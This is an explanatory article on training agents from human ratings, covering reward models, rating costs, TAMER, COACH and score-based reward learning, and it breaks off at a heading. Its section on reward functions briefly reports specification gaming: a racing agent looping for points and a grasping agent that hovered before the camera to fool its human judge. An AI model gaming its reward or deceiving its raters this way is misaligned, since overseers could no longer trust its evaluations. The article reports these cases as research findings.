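# Training agents from human ratings of their behaviour, and what the ratings cost

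## What it means to train an agent from ratings

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a computer program by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment and receives a number after each action. Over many attempts, it shifts towards behaviour that earns a higher total. Usually an engineer writes the rule that produces the numbers. In training from human ratings, people instead watch the agent and judge what it does, and an algorithm converts their judgements into something the agent can learn from. Researchers have trained simulated robots, game players and chatbots this way. These methods are called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) write in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people supply and refine the objective during RLHF training, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning a designer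 normally fixes it beforehand.

Training an agent from ratings is difficult because it requires people's time. A simulated agent can train day and night on a rented computer, but a person can watch only one clip at a time, gets tired and has to be paid.

### The parts of the problem

Gymnasium's *Walker2D*, a standard test task, simulates a flat, two-legged robot with a torso, thighs, lower legs and feet. Every 0.008 seconds, the agent reads the robot's state as 17 numbers, which give the height of the torso, the angles of the torso and joints, how fast each of these is changing, and the robot's forward speed. The agent then picks an action, which is six numbers that set the turning force at each hip, knee and ankle. The simulator calculates how the robot moves, and the cycle repeats until the robot falls over or reaches 1,000 steps (eight seconds).

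The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action based on what it observes. In current systems it is a neural network, and training means adjusting the network's weights. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run, and a segment is a short piece of a trajectory.

The reward function gives a number to each state and action. The walker earns 1 point for every step on which it is upright, plus its forward speed in metres per second, minus a small charge for using a lot of force. The return is the total over the run, often with later rewards counting for less:

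R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Each r is the reward at one step, and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. When γ is 1, the return is the sum of the rewards. When γ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for a little over a third of an immediate one. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest average return. That policy may not take the largest reward available at every step, since leaning forward may slightly reduce the reward now but lead to a rewarding stride later.

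Textbooks group these parts into a Markov decision process, or MDP, which consists of the possible states, the possible actions, the probabilities of getting from one state to another, the starting states, the discount factor and the reward function. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there.

### Why the reward function is the weak point

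Somebody had to choose the weights in the walker's reward function, and that choice affects what the robot learns. A robot that stands still for the whole run collects about 1,000 points, half of what it would get for walking at one metre per second. If the bonus for staying upright were ten times larger, the robot would have little reason to risk a fall by taking a step.

*Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes an agent that controlled a boat in a racing video game and was rewarded with the game's points. The agent found that it could earn the most points by looping endlessly in a harbour, repeatedly setting itself on fire, and it never finished the race. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the title phrase for any behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective but misses its purpose.

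For many tasks it is unclear how to write even a bad reward function. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, such as camera pixels and joint angles. Most people would recognise a well-scrambled egg on sight, but nobody knows how to describe one with such a formula.

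An MDP without its reward function is a decision problem without an objective. Papers write it MDP\R, where the backslash means "without". The agent can still act, but no trajectory is better than any other, so human judgement has to supply the objective. *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses a rating scale for this. It adds the number of rating classes, n, to the MDP\R and assumes that a person can put any trajectory segment into one of the classes, numbered 0 to n − 1. With n = 3, the classes might be bad, neutral and good.

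Most of these methods assume that the person has a consistent reward function in mind and that their judgements are evidence of it. This assumption is convenient but sometimes false. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) note that where quality is a matter of taste, there may be no true reward function.

### Kinds of feedback

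Ratings are one of several ways a person can teach an agent. The main options differ in how much information they provide and how much work they require.

| Feedback | What the person does | What the learner gets | What it asks of the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of each action | Watches live and marks actions good or bad | A score tied to one moment | Constant attention and quick reactions |
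| Rating of a trajectory or segment | Watches one clip and places it on a scale | One score covering many actions | The same standard from clip to clip |
| Comparison | Watches two clips and picks the better | An order, with no absolute level | Watching two clips for one answer |
| Demonstration | Performs the task | A good action for every step | The skill to do the task, and controls that make it possible |

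Demonstrations carry by far the most information, but they are useless for the walker because no person can set six joint forces 125 times a second by hand. Kaufmann and colleagues note that even where people can do the task, a learner that copies them struggles to get better than they are, and that what people do themselves is often not what they would want a machine to do. Judging how well a task is done is easier than doing it. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which an agent trained on people's ratings outperformed those same people at the task.

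The choice between rating single actions and rating whole trajectories is mainly a question of credit assignment, which means working out which actions led to the rating. Suppose the walker falls at step 400 because of a clumsy push-off at step 370. A rating of "bad" for the run applies to all 400 actions, most of which did not cause the fall. Rating every action would identify the faulty push-off, but it would take up to a thousand judgements for eight seconds of walking, each about a movement too brief to see. The usual compromise is to rate clips of a second or two, which are long enough for a person to understand and short enough that each rating covers fewer irrelevant actions.

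A person rating one clip at a time has no fixed reference point, so it is hard to stay consistent. After an hour of watching the robot fall flat, a rater may call a stagger "good", then find the same stagger poor a day later. In a comparison, the other clip serves as the reference point. But a comparison yields at most one bit of information when the only answers are "left" and "right", and White and colleagues point out that a person who picks the better of two terrible clips cannot also report that both are terrible. A five-class rating can carry up to 2.3 bits, provided that people use all five classes and use them consistently. Researchers have disagreed for a decade about which method makes better use of a rater's time.

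In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) compared six kinds of feedback: the last three in the table, corrections of a clip, descriptions (which score a type of situation instead of a clip) and comparisons between descriptions. They generated 10,000 examples of each kind and trained agents on each in ten simulated environments. The two kinds based on descriptions generally did best, but no kind did best in every environment, and demonstrations came out ahead for a swimming robot. A program produced all the feedback from the known true reward, so the experiment measures how much a learner can extract from each kind, not how much effort each would take a person. In their 2024 framework, Metz and colleagues rate demonstrations and descriptions among the most mentally demanding kinds to give. The results are therefore weaker evidence for descriptions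 than they seem, since a person could give 10,000 ratings in a tedious week, but perhaps nobody would agree to write and score 10,000 descriptions.

### The reward model

Using human ratings directly as an agent's reward fails for all but simple tasks. The agent needs a reward immediately after every step, so it would have to wait each time for a person to decide on a rating. It also needs a great many rewards. Christiano and colleagues call direct human reward "prohibitively expensive" for systems that learn from hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

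A reward model makes it possible to train an agent when people rate only a small sample of its behaviour. It is a second neural network that takes in a state and an action and predicts the reward a person would give. The network learns to reproduce people's judgements of the sample, then scores everything the agent does. In Christiano and colleagues' version, three processes run side by side: the policy acts and trains on the predicted rewards, people judge some of the resulting segments of behaviour, and the reward model is repeatedly refitted to all the judgements collected so far. Their raters saw less than 1% of what the agent did.

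With ratings on a numerical scale, the fitting can be ordinary regression. In the 2025 experiments by Metz and colleagues, the predicted rewards along a segment should add up to the rating v that the segment received, and training makes the average squared error as small as possible:

error = (v − Σ r̂)²

Here r̂ is the predicted reward for one step and Σ adds it up over the segment. If a 50-step clip of the walker is rated 7 out of 10, any 50 numbers that add up to 7 fit that rating, so we can't tell from that clip alone which steps were good. But suppose clips in which the torso pitches forward keep getting 2s and 3s while otherwise similar clips get 7s. The easiest way to fit all these ratings is to predict low reward for pitching forward. The network thus does credit assignment statistically, by pooling many imprecise ratings. Comparisons need a different formula, the Bradley–Terry model,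 which turns the difference between two clips' predicted totals into a probability that a person prefers one of them.

A reward model that stands in for the rater also learns the rater's mistakes. The DeepMind post on specification gaming describes an agent that was supposed to learn to grasp an object but instead learned to hover between the object and the camera, which fooled the person judging it. The reward model also makes its own errors when the agent does something unlike any clip people have rated, because its prediction is then little better than a guess. People can correct these errors by rating more clips, but that takes more work.

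### What the ratings cost

The bill for human feedback follows from simple arithmetic:

cost = (number of judgements × time per judgement × hourly pay) + recruitment, training and checking

The part after the plus sign is easy to forget. In some of the projects that Kaufmann and colleagues survey, researchers screened their raters, wrote them detailed instructions, answered their questions and sent back comments on their work. Checking the ratings also adds to the first part. If a second person re-rates every tenth clip to see whether the two raters agree, the rating hours go up by a tenth.

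White and colleagues trained their agents for 4 million steps and cut the behaviour into segments of 50 steps, which makes 80,000 clips. Participants in their study rated about 14 clips a minute. At a slightly more cautious ten a minute, having people rate every clip would take about 133 hours, or more than three weeks of full-time work. At the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, the raters' pay would come to roughly $970 before overhead. For the walker, 4 million steps is less than nine hours of movement, so the rating would take about fifteen times as long as the behaviour itself. That covers one training run of one robot on one task. If the run fails, or someone wants the robot to hop instead, much of the rating may have to be paid for again.

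In practice, a reward model does most of the rating, so people need to supply far fewer ratings. White and colleagues used only 1,000 ratings to train a simulated walker. A program supplied them, but a person giving ten a minute would need an hour and forty minutes. When Christiano and colleagues used real people to train an agent to play an Atari game, it took about 5,000 comparisons, which came to around five hours of work and $36 at the minimum wage. The computing cost about $25. They concluded that further savings on feedback would soon matter little, because computing already cost about as much as the raters' time. That was reasonable for short clips of video games, which almost anyone can judge in a few seconds, but it does not apply to computer code, where the rater has to be a programmer and each judgement may take far longer.

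Later work has tried to lower the cost of ratings in three ways. The first is to rate fewer clips and choose them well, for instance by training several reward models and asking people only about the clips on which the models' predictions differ. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, this usually works better than choosing at random, but not always, and in some of the experiments by Christiano and colleagues it made the results worse. The second is to get more information from each judgement, with a finer rating scale or a better way of fitting the reward model to the answers. The third is to use a cheaper rater, such as a crowd worker instead of an expert or, more recently, another AI model instead of a person. A cheaper rater who makes more mistakes can still be expensive, because somebody has to check the work.

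## 2001 to 2017: a trainer scores each action as it happens

In early systems, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm used each rating directly as the reward for the action the agent had just taken, with no reward model.

*Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, describes a program that played a character in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where people chatted and typed commands to act out gestures. Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as raising a topic, introducing two users, starting a word game called a roll call, or staying silent. Anyone could type "reward" or "punish" in response, and a hug or a spank counted as a weaker reward or punishment. The algorithm learned each user's preferences separately and combined those of whoever was in the room.

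Over five months in 2000, Cobot took 63,123 actions and collected 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 people, or about one for every 20 actions. Most of these people soon lost interest, and 218 of them gave 20 ratings or fewer, too few to learn much from. One enthusiast, "User M", gave 594, and the policy Cobot learned for User M chose roll calls, which User M had been rewarding, 99% of the time. Yet the average reward fell over the five months, both overall and from User M, because people got bored with things they had liked and satisfied users saw no need to keep typing "reward". The fall, which would normally be a sign of failure in reinforcement learning, was therefore partly a sign that Cobot had succeeded.

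In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot to bake a cake in a virtual kitchen. Participants could drag the mouse at any moment to send the robot a reward between −1 and 1, and earned $5 to $10 depending on how well it learned. All but one succeeded, but participants did not use the rewards as the algorithm was designed to interpret them. When the robot faced the shelf, 15 of the 18 rewarded an empty bowl or tray on it. They can only have meant "use this next", but the algorithm applied the reward to what the robot had already done. In a second paper with the same main title, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) modified the robot to accept guidance, and it learned significantly better on several measures when taught by a new group of users.

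On average, 69.8% of the participants' rewards were positive. Most participants gave more praise than punishment even in the first quarter of training, when the robot was still performing badly. This bias towards positive rewards causes serious problems for an agent that tries to maximise its total reward.

### Positive reward cycles

Suppose a dog has to walk home along a six-step path that bends around a flower bed. Its owner gives +0.5 for each step along the path and −0.5 for each step in the flowers. Following the path home earns the dog 6 × 0.5 = 3, and then the walk is over.

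Now suppose the dog takes three steps along the path, cuts back through the flowers for two steps, and steps onto the path again where it started. The owner praises the first three steps, scolds the next two, and praises the return to the path:

one lap = 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = +1

The dog is back at the start with a net reward of 1. If it maximises the plain sum of rewards, it should keep doing laps and never go home, because one more lap before going home always adds 1. A big treat at the door doesn't help, since the treat will still be there after the next lap. This is a positive reward cycle, and it arises here even though each rating makes sense as a comment on its step.

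Heavy enough discounting can break the cycle. With γ at 0.99, circling forever is worth about 17 and going home about 2.9, so the treat at the door would have to be about thirty times as large as ordinary praise to bring the dog in. With γ at 0.75, circling is worth 1.1 and going home 1.6, so the dog goes home.

Real people do rate this way. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), 39 people trained virtual dogs on a task much like this one, using a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). Their ratings for a six-step loop through the garden added up to +1.20 on average, and 36 of the 39 trainers gave it a positive total. Nearly all of them also said that a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing, so they weren't assuming that the dog ignored future rewards. Ho and colleagues conclude that people mean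 a rating as a comment on whether the action was right, and expect the learner to take it that way.

These dogs made isolated, scripted moves, so the trainers never saw one exploit the loop. In a second experiment, 37 people each trained a single dog over eight simulated days, and on the last day it walked the loop. People scored a dog they had been training for a while less generously, and the average total fell to +0.67, but 24 of the 37 trainers still gave the lap a positive total.

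In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone tested how such ratings affect a learning agent. They took records from 19 people who had trained a simulated car to get out of a valley by rocking back and forth, a standard test called Mountain Car. They fitted a reward model to each person's ratings, then had a reinforcement learning algorithm maximise the predicted reward at various discount factors (γ). With γ at 1, the car failed to reach the hilltop within the time limit under all 19 models, and with γ at 0.99 it failed under 18. Yet under every model, it collected more predicted human reward at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. Of 46 trainers whose records Knox and Stone checked, 45 had given more positive than negative reward in total, so an agent could collect reward by looping through the same actions without finishing the task. However, the 19 people had rated agents that considered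 only immediate reward (γ = 0), and might have rated a far-sighted agent differently.

Earlier systems had mostly avoided this problem by discounting future reward heavily. The kitchen robot, for example, used γ = 0.75. Knox and Stone found heavy discounting in every earlier project they examined, though nobody had remarked on it. Knox and Stone (2014) later solved the problem another way, by making the task continue after the agent reaches the goal. Reaching the goal then no longer ends the praise, and agents that planned ahead could learn successfully from human reward.

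### TAMER: the rating as a label

The simplest remedy is to set γ to 0, so that the agent ignores future ratings. Knox and Stone (2008) had already built a method that does this, *TAMER* (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). They argued that a person who praises a move has already thought about where it leads, so the agent doesn't need to add up later rewards. The rating is a label on recent behaviour, and learning to predict labels is ordinary supervised learning, like learning to recognise cats in photographs.

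TAMER assumes that the trainer has some function H(s, a) in mind, which gives the rating that action a deserves in state s. The agent learns an estimate of it, Ĥ, and repeats four steps:

1. For each action available in the current state, compute the predicted rating Ĥ(s, a).
2. Take the action with the highest prediction.
3. Collect the trainer's rating h. In the experiments, pressing the "p" key counted as +1 and "n" as −1, and repeated presses added up.
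4. If h is not zero, compute the error, h − Ĥ(s, a), and adjust the model to make it smaller.

In the computer game Tetris, where the player stacks falling pieces and clears each row that fills up, an action was the final position of a piece. The model described the board with 22 numbers, such as the height of each column and the number of covered holes, and predicted the rating as a weighted sum of how much the action changed each number. The update for each weight was

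new weight = old weight + α × error × change in that number

where α is a small step size. Suppose all the weights start at zero, and the agent places a piece that leaves one hole. The trainer presses "n". The prediction was 0 and the rating is −1, so the error is −1, and with α at 0.01 the weight on holes drops to −0.01. Every move that would leave a hole, anywhere on the board, now has a slightly lower prediction. This is how a few hundred key presses can train an agent for a game with far more possible boards than anyone could rate.

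The agent always takes the action with the highest prediction and never experiments on its own, but the trainer can stop it from getting stuck with a bad habit. If the agent repeats a bad move, the trainer keeps pressing "n" until the prediction for that move drops below the prediction for another, and the agent tries the other one.

When the trainer is silent, the model does not change. Knox and Stone reasoned that a silent trainer may be distracted, or may have left because the agent already plays well. If silence counted as a rating of zero, the model's predictions for good moves would start falling towards zero once the trainer left, and the agent could lose what it had learned. Cobot's falling average reward shows how common it is for people to stop rating an agent when they are satisfied with it.

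### Allowing for reaction time

In Tetris the agent placed less than one piece a second, so trainers could rate each placement. In Mountain Car the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, so by the time a trainer saw a mistake and pressed a key, it had taken several more actions.

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, dealt with the trainer's delay by spreading each rating over recent actions, using a probability distribution for the delay. For Mountain Car, they assumed that the trainer was reacting to something that happened between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds before the key press, with every moment in that window equally likely. Each action's share of the credit is the probability that the trainer was reacting to it.

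Suppose the trainer presses "p", for a positive rating, just as a 150-millisecond action ends. Credit goes to actions in the window from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds before the press. The action that just ended began too recently for anyone to have reacted to it, so it gets none. The action before it ran from 0.30 to 0.15 seconds before the press, which covers a quarter of the window, so it gets 0.25. The two actions before that get 0.375 each, and the shares add up to 1. The algorithm then averages the descriptions of the actions, weighted by their shares, and fits the model's prediction for that average to the rating. Each update is imprecise, but a good action will repeatedly fall in the window before a "p".

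### How well TAMER learned

Nine people, four of whom had no background in computer science, trained Tetris agents. Knox and Stone told them to expect about 10 minutes of practice and 15 minutes of real training. By the third game, the agents cleared 65.89 lines on average. The best comparable learner without a trainer cleared about 5 lines in its third game and needed 120 games to reach 50.

Other programs eventually did far better. One used a genetic algorithm, which breeds new players from the best of the previous generation. After 3,000 games it cleared 586,103 lines per game, nearly 9,000 times as many as the human-trained agents, but it showed no improvement in the first 500. Another reached 348,895 lines after 5,000 games. Knox and Stone suspected that their simple model and update rule limited TAMER's performance more than the trainers did. Live training did produce a decent player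 quickly. That speed matters most for physical robots, which wear out and break things while they practise, because thousands of practice games are easy to run on a computer.

The Mountain Car results were closer. The 19 trainers' agents did better on average than a standard algorithm tuned for quick learning. For the first five attempts they also beat a version tuned for longer runs, which then caught up. Agents with the five best trainers beat both versions throughout, while those with the five worst fell somewhat behind the version tuned for longer runs.

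Because a TAMER agent ignores the future, its trainer has to "micromanage the agent's behavior", as Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) admit in *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback*. An agent that plans towards a goal can find a new route when somebody blocks the old one, but a TAMER agent has learned only which actions people have praised. Ignoring the future also doesn't prevent every problem caused by over-generous ratings. In the first dog experiment by Ho and colleagues, 17 of the 39 people tended to reward any step on the path, including steps away from the house. With such a trainer, an agent that takes the action with the highest predicted rating has no reason to prefer one direction and could wander back and forth.

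### The same action can earn praise or blame

TAMER's model assigns one rating to each combination of state and action. Knox and Stone suspected from the start that this was too simple, because trainers would raise their standards as the agent improved. They therefore kept updating the model so that it could adjust to the changing standards.

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether people's ratings depend on what the agent usually does. Crowd workers trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. The experimenters told each worker that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. For two rounds the dog behaved as described: bad dogs cut straight across the green squares, alright dogs avoided them by a needlessly long route, and good dogs took the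 shortest permitted route. In the third round every dog took the alright route. The experimenters compared how workers rated the first step of that round, which was the same in all three groups, on a scale from −50 to 50.

| Dog's behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean rating of the same step |
|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

People tended to praise the step as an improvement when it followed bad behaviour, and to punish it when it followed alright or good behaviour. Individual ratings varied a lot, with standard deviations above 20, and the average after bad behaviour was only just distinguishable from zero. But the gap between that average and each of the other two was statistically clear, and this gap undermines a fixed H(s, a). The alright and good groups did not clearly differ from each other.

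MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that such ratings resemble a quantity called the advantage function:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then behaves as usual. V(s) is the return it can expect if it behaves as usual from s onwards. The advantage is therefore how much better or worse the action is than what the agent usually does in s.

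Suppose cutting across the green squares is worth 2, the long route 6 and the shortest permitted route 10. The long route has an advantage of about 6 − 2 = +4 for a dog that nearly always cuts across, since its V is about 2, but about 6 − 10 = −4 for a dog that nearly always takes the shortest permitted route, since its V is about 10. Once a dog takes the shortest permitted route every time, the advantage of that route is 10 − 10 = 0, which also explains why trainers stop praising the dog for taking it.

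The experiment only partly supports this. Under the formula, a dog that takes the long route every time should get a rating near zero for taking it again, but people gave such dogs an average of −18.3, the lowest of the three. They seem to have punished the lack of progress, which the formula doesn't account for.

### COACH: the rating changes the policy directly

MacGlashan and colleagues built a learning algorithm on this idea and called it COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. In an ordinary actor-critic algorithm, one component (the actor) chooses actions while another (the critic) estimates whether each went better or worse than expected. In COACH, the trainer does the critic's job. There is no model of the ratings, and each rating f changes the policy directly:

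Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here θ is the set of adjustable numbers in the policy, and Δθ is the change to them. The policy picks action a in state s with probability π(s, a), and ∇π(s, a) is the direction to move θ to make that action more likely. A positive f moves θ in that direction, a negative f moves it in the opposite direction, and silence (f = 0) leaves it unchanged. Dividing by π(s, a) makes each update larger for rare actions, which compensates for their being picked less often.

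If the ratings equal the advantage on average, this procedure is guaranteed to settle on a policy that no small change can improve. Real trainers can only approximate the advantage, because they can't see the agent's action probabilities and have to guess them from what it does.

COACH handles the trainer's reaction time more crudely than TAMER does, by applying each rating to what the agent did a fixed number of steps earlier. It also keeps a fading record of the actions before that, so the rating affects them too. The trainer can choose whether this record fades quickly or slowly.

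MacGlashan and colleagues tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, which chose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds. One of them trained it with a games controller that could send +1, +4 or −1. Ratings of +1 and −1 mostly affected the last second or so of behaviour, while a +4 affected behaviour from the previous several minutes. The robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball and backing away from it, each in under two minutes. To teach it to drive to a cylinder, the trainer first taught it to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and gave a single +4. After that, the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball.

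TAMER learned three of the five behaviours and failed at the two that involved combining simpler ones. It could not learn from the lure because it has no way to apply one rating to a long stretch of past behaviour. In the other task, going back and forth between the ball and the cylinder, the robot forgot some of what it had learned about the ball after it learned about the cylinder. In a separate test of this forgetting, the trainer gave the robot many rapid rewards for staying still when it saw the ball, which added up to a large rating. Later the trainer rewarded it just once for staying still with both ball and cylinder in view, and the robot promptly moved forward. The single reward had lowered TAMER's estimate of the value of staying still. With COACH, any positive rating makes an action more likely. The comparison illustrates this flaw in TAMER but is weak evidence about which method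 is better overall, since the only trainer was one of COACH's inventors and used the kind of feedback COACH was designed for.

### Deep TAMER

For the TurtleBot trials, MacGlashan and colleagues had chosen by hand the colours that mattered in the camera image. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, replaced TAMER's weighted sum with a neural network that works from raw images, and tested it on the Atari game *Bowling*. Two successive screens contain 51,200 pixel values, far too many to learn about from a few minutes of key presses. So they first trained part of the network on recordings of random play to compress the screens into 100 numbers, before anyone rated the agent. They also stored every rating and trained on it repeatedly, instead of using it once.

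Nine people each practised for 10 minutes and then trained an agent for 15, giving around 1,000 ratings. After seven minutes of training, the agents' average score passed the trainers' own average, and six of the nine agents ended up bowling better than their trainers. The original TAMER learned nothing useful from the same images. Standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms, rewarded with the game's score, failed to learn the game well even after 50 to 100 million steps. Warnell and colleagues tested only *Bowling*, which suits a human trainer unusually well because the score arrives long after the throw that earned it, while a person can see at once that the aim was off.

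They also found that reaction time is only part of the delay. Trainers tended to wait until they saw how many pins fell, so their ratings came two to four seconds after the throw or spin that mattered. A window stretching back four seconds worked better than the shorter one Knox and Stone had suggested.

### A person has to be there

Live rating is very cheap when it works, because fifteen minutes of a trainer's time costs less than $2 at the US minimum wage. But the agent can learn only while someone watches, and only as fast as that person can follow. A trainer would need about 36 fifteen-minute sessions to watch the almost nine hours of movement in White and colleagues' training run.

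People rarely keep training an agent that long. In the 2008 Tetris experiment, feedback fell sharply after the third game, and most trainers had stopped by the end of the fifth because they thought they couldn't improve the agent any further. The written instructions for Mountain Car included a warning that one of the biggest dangers to the results was trainers deciding the agent was "good enough" when it could be much better.

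The virtual kitchen is an exception. Thomaz and colleagues expected feedback to drop off, but participants averaged 0.77 rewards per action and gave more as training went on. In interviews, some said they had realised that their rewards were working. People seem to keep rating while they can see progress, and stop once they are satisfied or have given up. When the ratings stop, an algorithm can't tell which of these is the reason. COACH and TAMER don't get worse without ratings, but they stop learning. To learn from behaviour that nobody watched live, an agent needs ratings that people can give afterwards, such as a single score for a whole recorded run.

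## 2014 to 2017: from scoring whole trajectories to comparing them

A person who rates recordings doesn't have to keep up with the agent. They can watch a run an hour later, replay it, and skip most of what the agent did. But somebody has to decide which runs are worth rating, and an algorithm has to work out which parts of a run led to its score.

### Asking only when the answer is informative

In *Active Reward Learning* (2014), Daniel, Viering and colleagues trained a robot arm with a five-fingered hand to pick up a small cardboard box full of metal bars. The robot sensed only the forces at its fingertips. In each trial it attempted 150 grasps, in ten batches of 15, and an expert rated a few of the grasps on a scale from −1,000 to 1,000.

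The reward model predicted the expert's rating of the whole grasp from the fingertip forces. It was a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty with every prediction. The prediction stays close to the expert's ratings, with little uncertainty, when the expert has rated several grasps with similar forces, but it falls towards zero and becomes very uncertain for a grasp unlike any the expert has rated.

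After each batch, the algorithm looked for the grasp with the best chance of beating the highest-rated one so far. If the expert had already rated that grasp, the algorithm requested nothing. Otherwise the robot repeated the grasp for the expert, but only if

σ / √β > λ

Here σ is the model's uncertainty about the grasp, √β is the typical random error in the expert's ratings, and λ is a threshold that the experimenter sets. On the real robot λ was 3, so if the expert's ratings were typically off by 40 points, the algorithm would request a rating only when the model's uncertainty exceeded 120 points. In simulations with a program as the rater, raising λ from 1.3 to 1.5 halved the number of ratings and moderately reduced performance. With a much higher value, the robot could not learn the task.

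The real robot learned a good grasp in all three trials, from 6, 12 and 27 ratings. The third trial took more because a thumb joint failed partway through. The old grasp stopped working, the new ones produced unfamiliar forces, and the algorithm requested more ratings from the expert. In a further trial, the robot learned to grasp a wooden pestle using only the ratings from the first trial. Daniel and colleagues also tried a hand-written reward function that aimed for a certain total force. With it, the robot learned to lift the box but not to keep it the right way up.

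These rating counts are tiny partly because the model only had to learn to turn a few force readings, which the researchers had picked in advance, into a score. *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function* (Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues, 2015) added another rule for choosing questions and tested it on a real robot that had to swing a pendulum upright.

### Dividing a score among the steps

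A grasp is a single movement, so one score for the whole of it is enough. A robot crossing a field makes a decision at every step and needs a reward for each. El Asri, Geist and colleagues (2016), in *Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, obtained these rewards by treating the score as their sum:

v = r(s₀) + γr(s₁) + γ²r(s₂) + … + noise

Here v is the rater's score for the run, r(s) is the unknown reward for being in state s, and the noise covers inconsistency and rounding. They assumed that r(s) is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of the state, such as the type of ground under the robot. The score for a run is then a weighted sum too, with the same weights, and ordinary linear regression can find them. It picks the weights w that minimise

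Σᵢ (vᵢ − w·mᵢ)²

where mᵢ lists how much of each feature run i contained, with later steps discounted, and w·mᵢ is the score that the weights predict for the run.

Suppose a delivery robot crosses squares of road, grass and mud, and a rater scores three runs. To keep the arithmetic simple, γ is 1 and the rater makes no errors.

| Run | Road squares | Grass squares | Mud squares | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
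| A | 3 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The rater scored only whole runs, but the reward for each kind of square can be worked out from those scores. Run A has two more road squares and two fewer grass squares than run B, and its score is 2 points higher, so a road square is worth 1 point more than a grass square. For A to total 7, road must be worth 2 and grass 1. In run C, the road and grass account for 5 points but the score is only 2, so the mud square must be worth −3.

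If the rater had mistakenly given run B a 6, the same calculation would put road at 1.875, grass at 1.375 and mud at −3.125. Because there are only as many runs as unknowns, the weights fit the mistaken rating exactly. More runs would let errors in different directions partly cancel out.

The method breaks down when features always occur together. Suppose every patch of mud has a grass verge, so that each run crosses as much grass as mud:

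| Run | Road squares | Grass squares | Mud squares | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 3 | −4 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Comparing A with C shows that road is worth 2, which leaves −2 for a grass square and a mud square together. Grass could be worth 1 and mud −3, or grass −3 and mud 1, and all three scores would fit either way. Scoring more runs with equal numbers of grass and mud squares wouldn't settle it. *Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories* (Burchfiel, Tomasi and Parr, 2016) states that, in general, the rater must score at least k linearly independent runs to determine the values of k features, meaning that no run's feature totals are a weighted sum of the others'.

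Sending the robot through mud with no grass nearby would fix this, but it requires finding a policy with a chosen mix of features. Burchfiel and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast on every large case. When they had too few runs, they used LASSO, a form of regression that assumes most features don't matter and favours solutions where most weights are zero.

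Regression also assumes that raters score a run by adding up the value of each part. If a rater scores mainly by how a run ended, the fitted weights will give credit to whatever happened earlier in the runs that ended well.

### How much error the scores can contain

Burchfiel and colleagues tested the method on a satellite photograph, which they divided into 1,350 squares of road, grass, dirt, shrubs and trees. A program scored random walks across it. With 30 walks and scores rounded to five levels, the learned reward led to a policy worth over 80% of the best possible one. When they shifted each score at random by up to 100% of its value, nine walks were enough to reach almost 80%. When they gave the learner about 63,000 image features, most of them irrelevant, it reached 88% from 30 exact scores.

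These percentages slightly overstate how well the method did, because 0% would mean spending the entire run on the worst terrain, and even an aimless walker does better than that. The random errors were also easier to deal with than human ones, because they were independent from one walk to the next and so tended to cancel out. A rater who grows stricter over an afternoon makes errors that are all in the same direction.

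El Asri and colleagues compared scoring with learning from demonstrations in small artificial environments where they could vary how good the demonstrator was. With 300 runs, one demonstration-based method matched the scoring method only if the demonstrator acted optimally in roughly 40% of states, and another only if it did so in roughly 60%. With 500 runs, these thresholds rose to 55% and 80%. Scores are therefore most useful when there is plenty of recorded behaviour and much of it is poor, as in the logs of a system already in use.

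They also applied the method to a spoken dialogue system that books appointments. Using 1,734 real conversations that users had rated from 1 to 10, they fitted a model to predict a user's score from facts such as the number of turns and how often speech recognition failed. They then used the model to score simulated conversations. A policy trained on 1,500 of those needed 4.8 turns per conversation, against 6.5 for a policy written by hand. The predicted user score rose only from 8.27 to 8.45, and a measure of how well the chosen slot suited both sides fell from 0.88 to 0.79. The same model scored the conversations in both training and the final evaluation, so the experiment doesn't show that real callers would prefer shorter calls with worse appointments.

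### What a total score can guarantee
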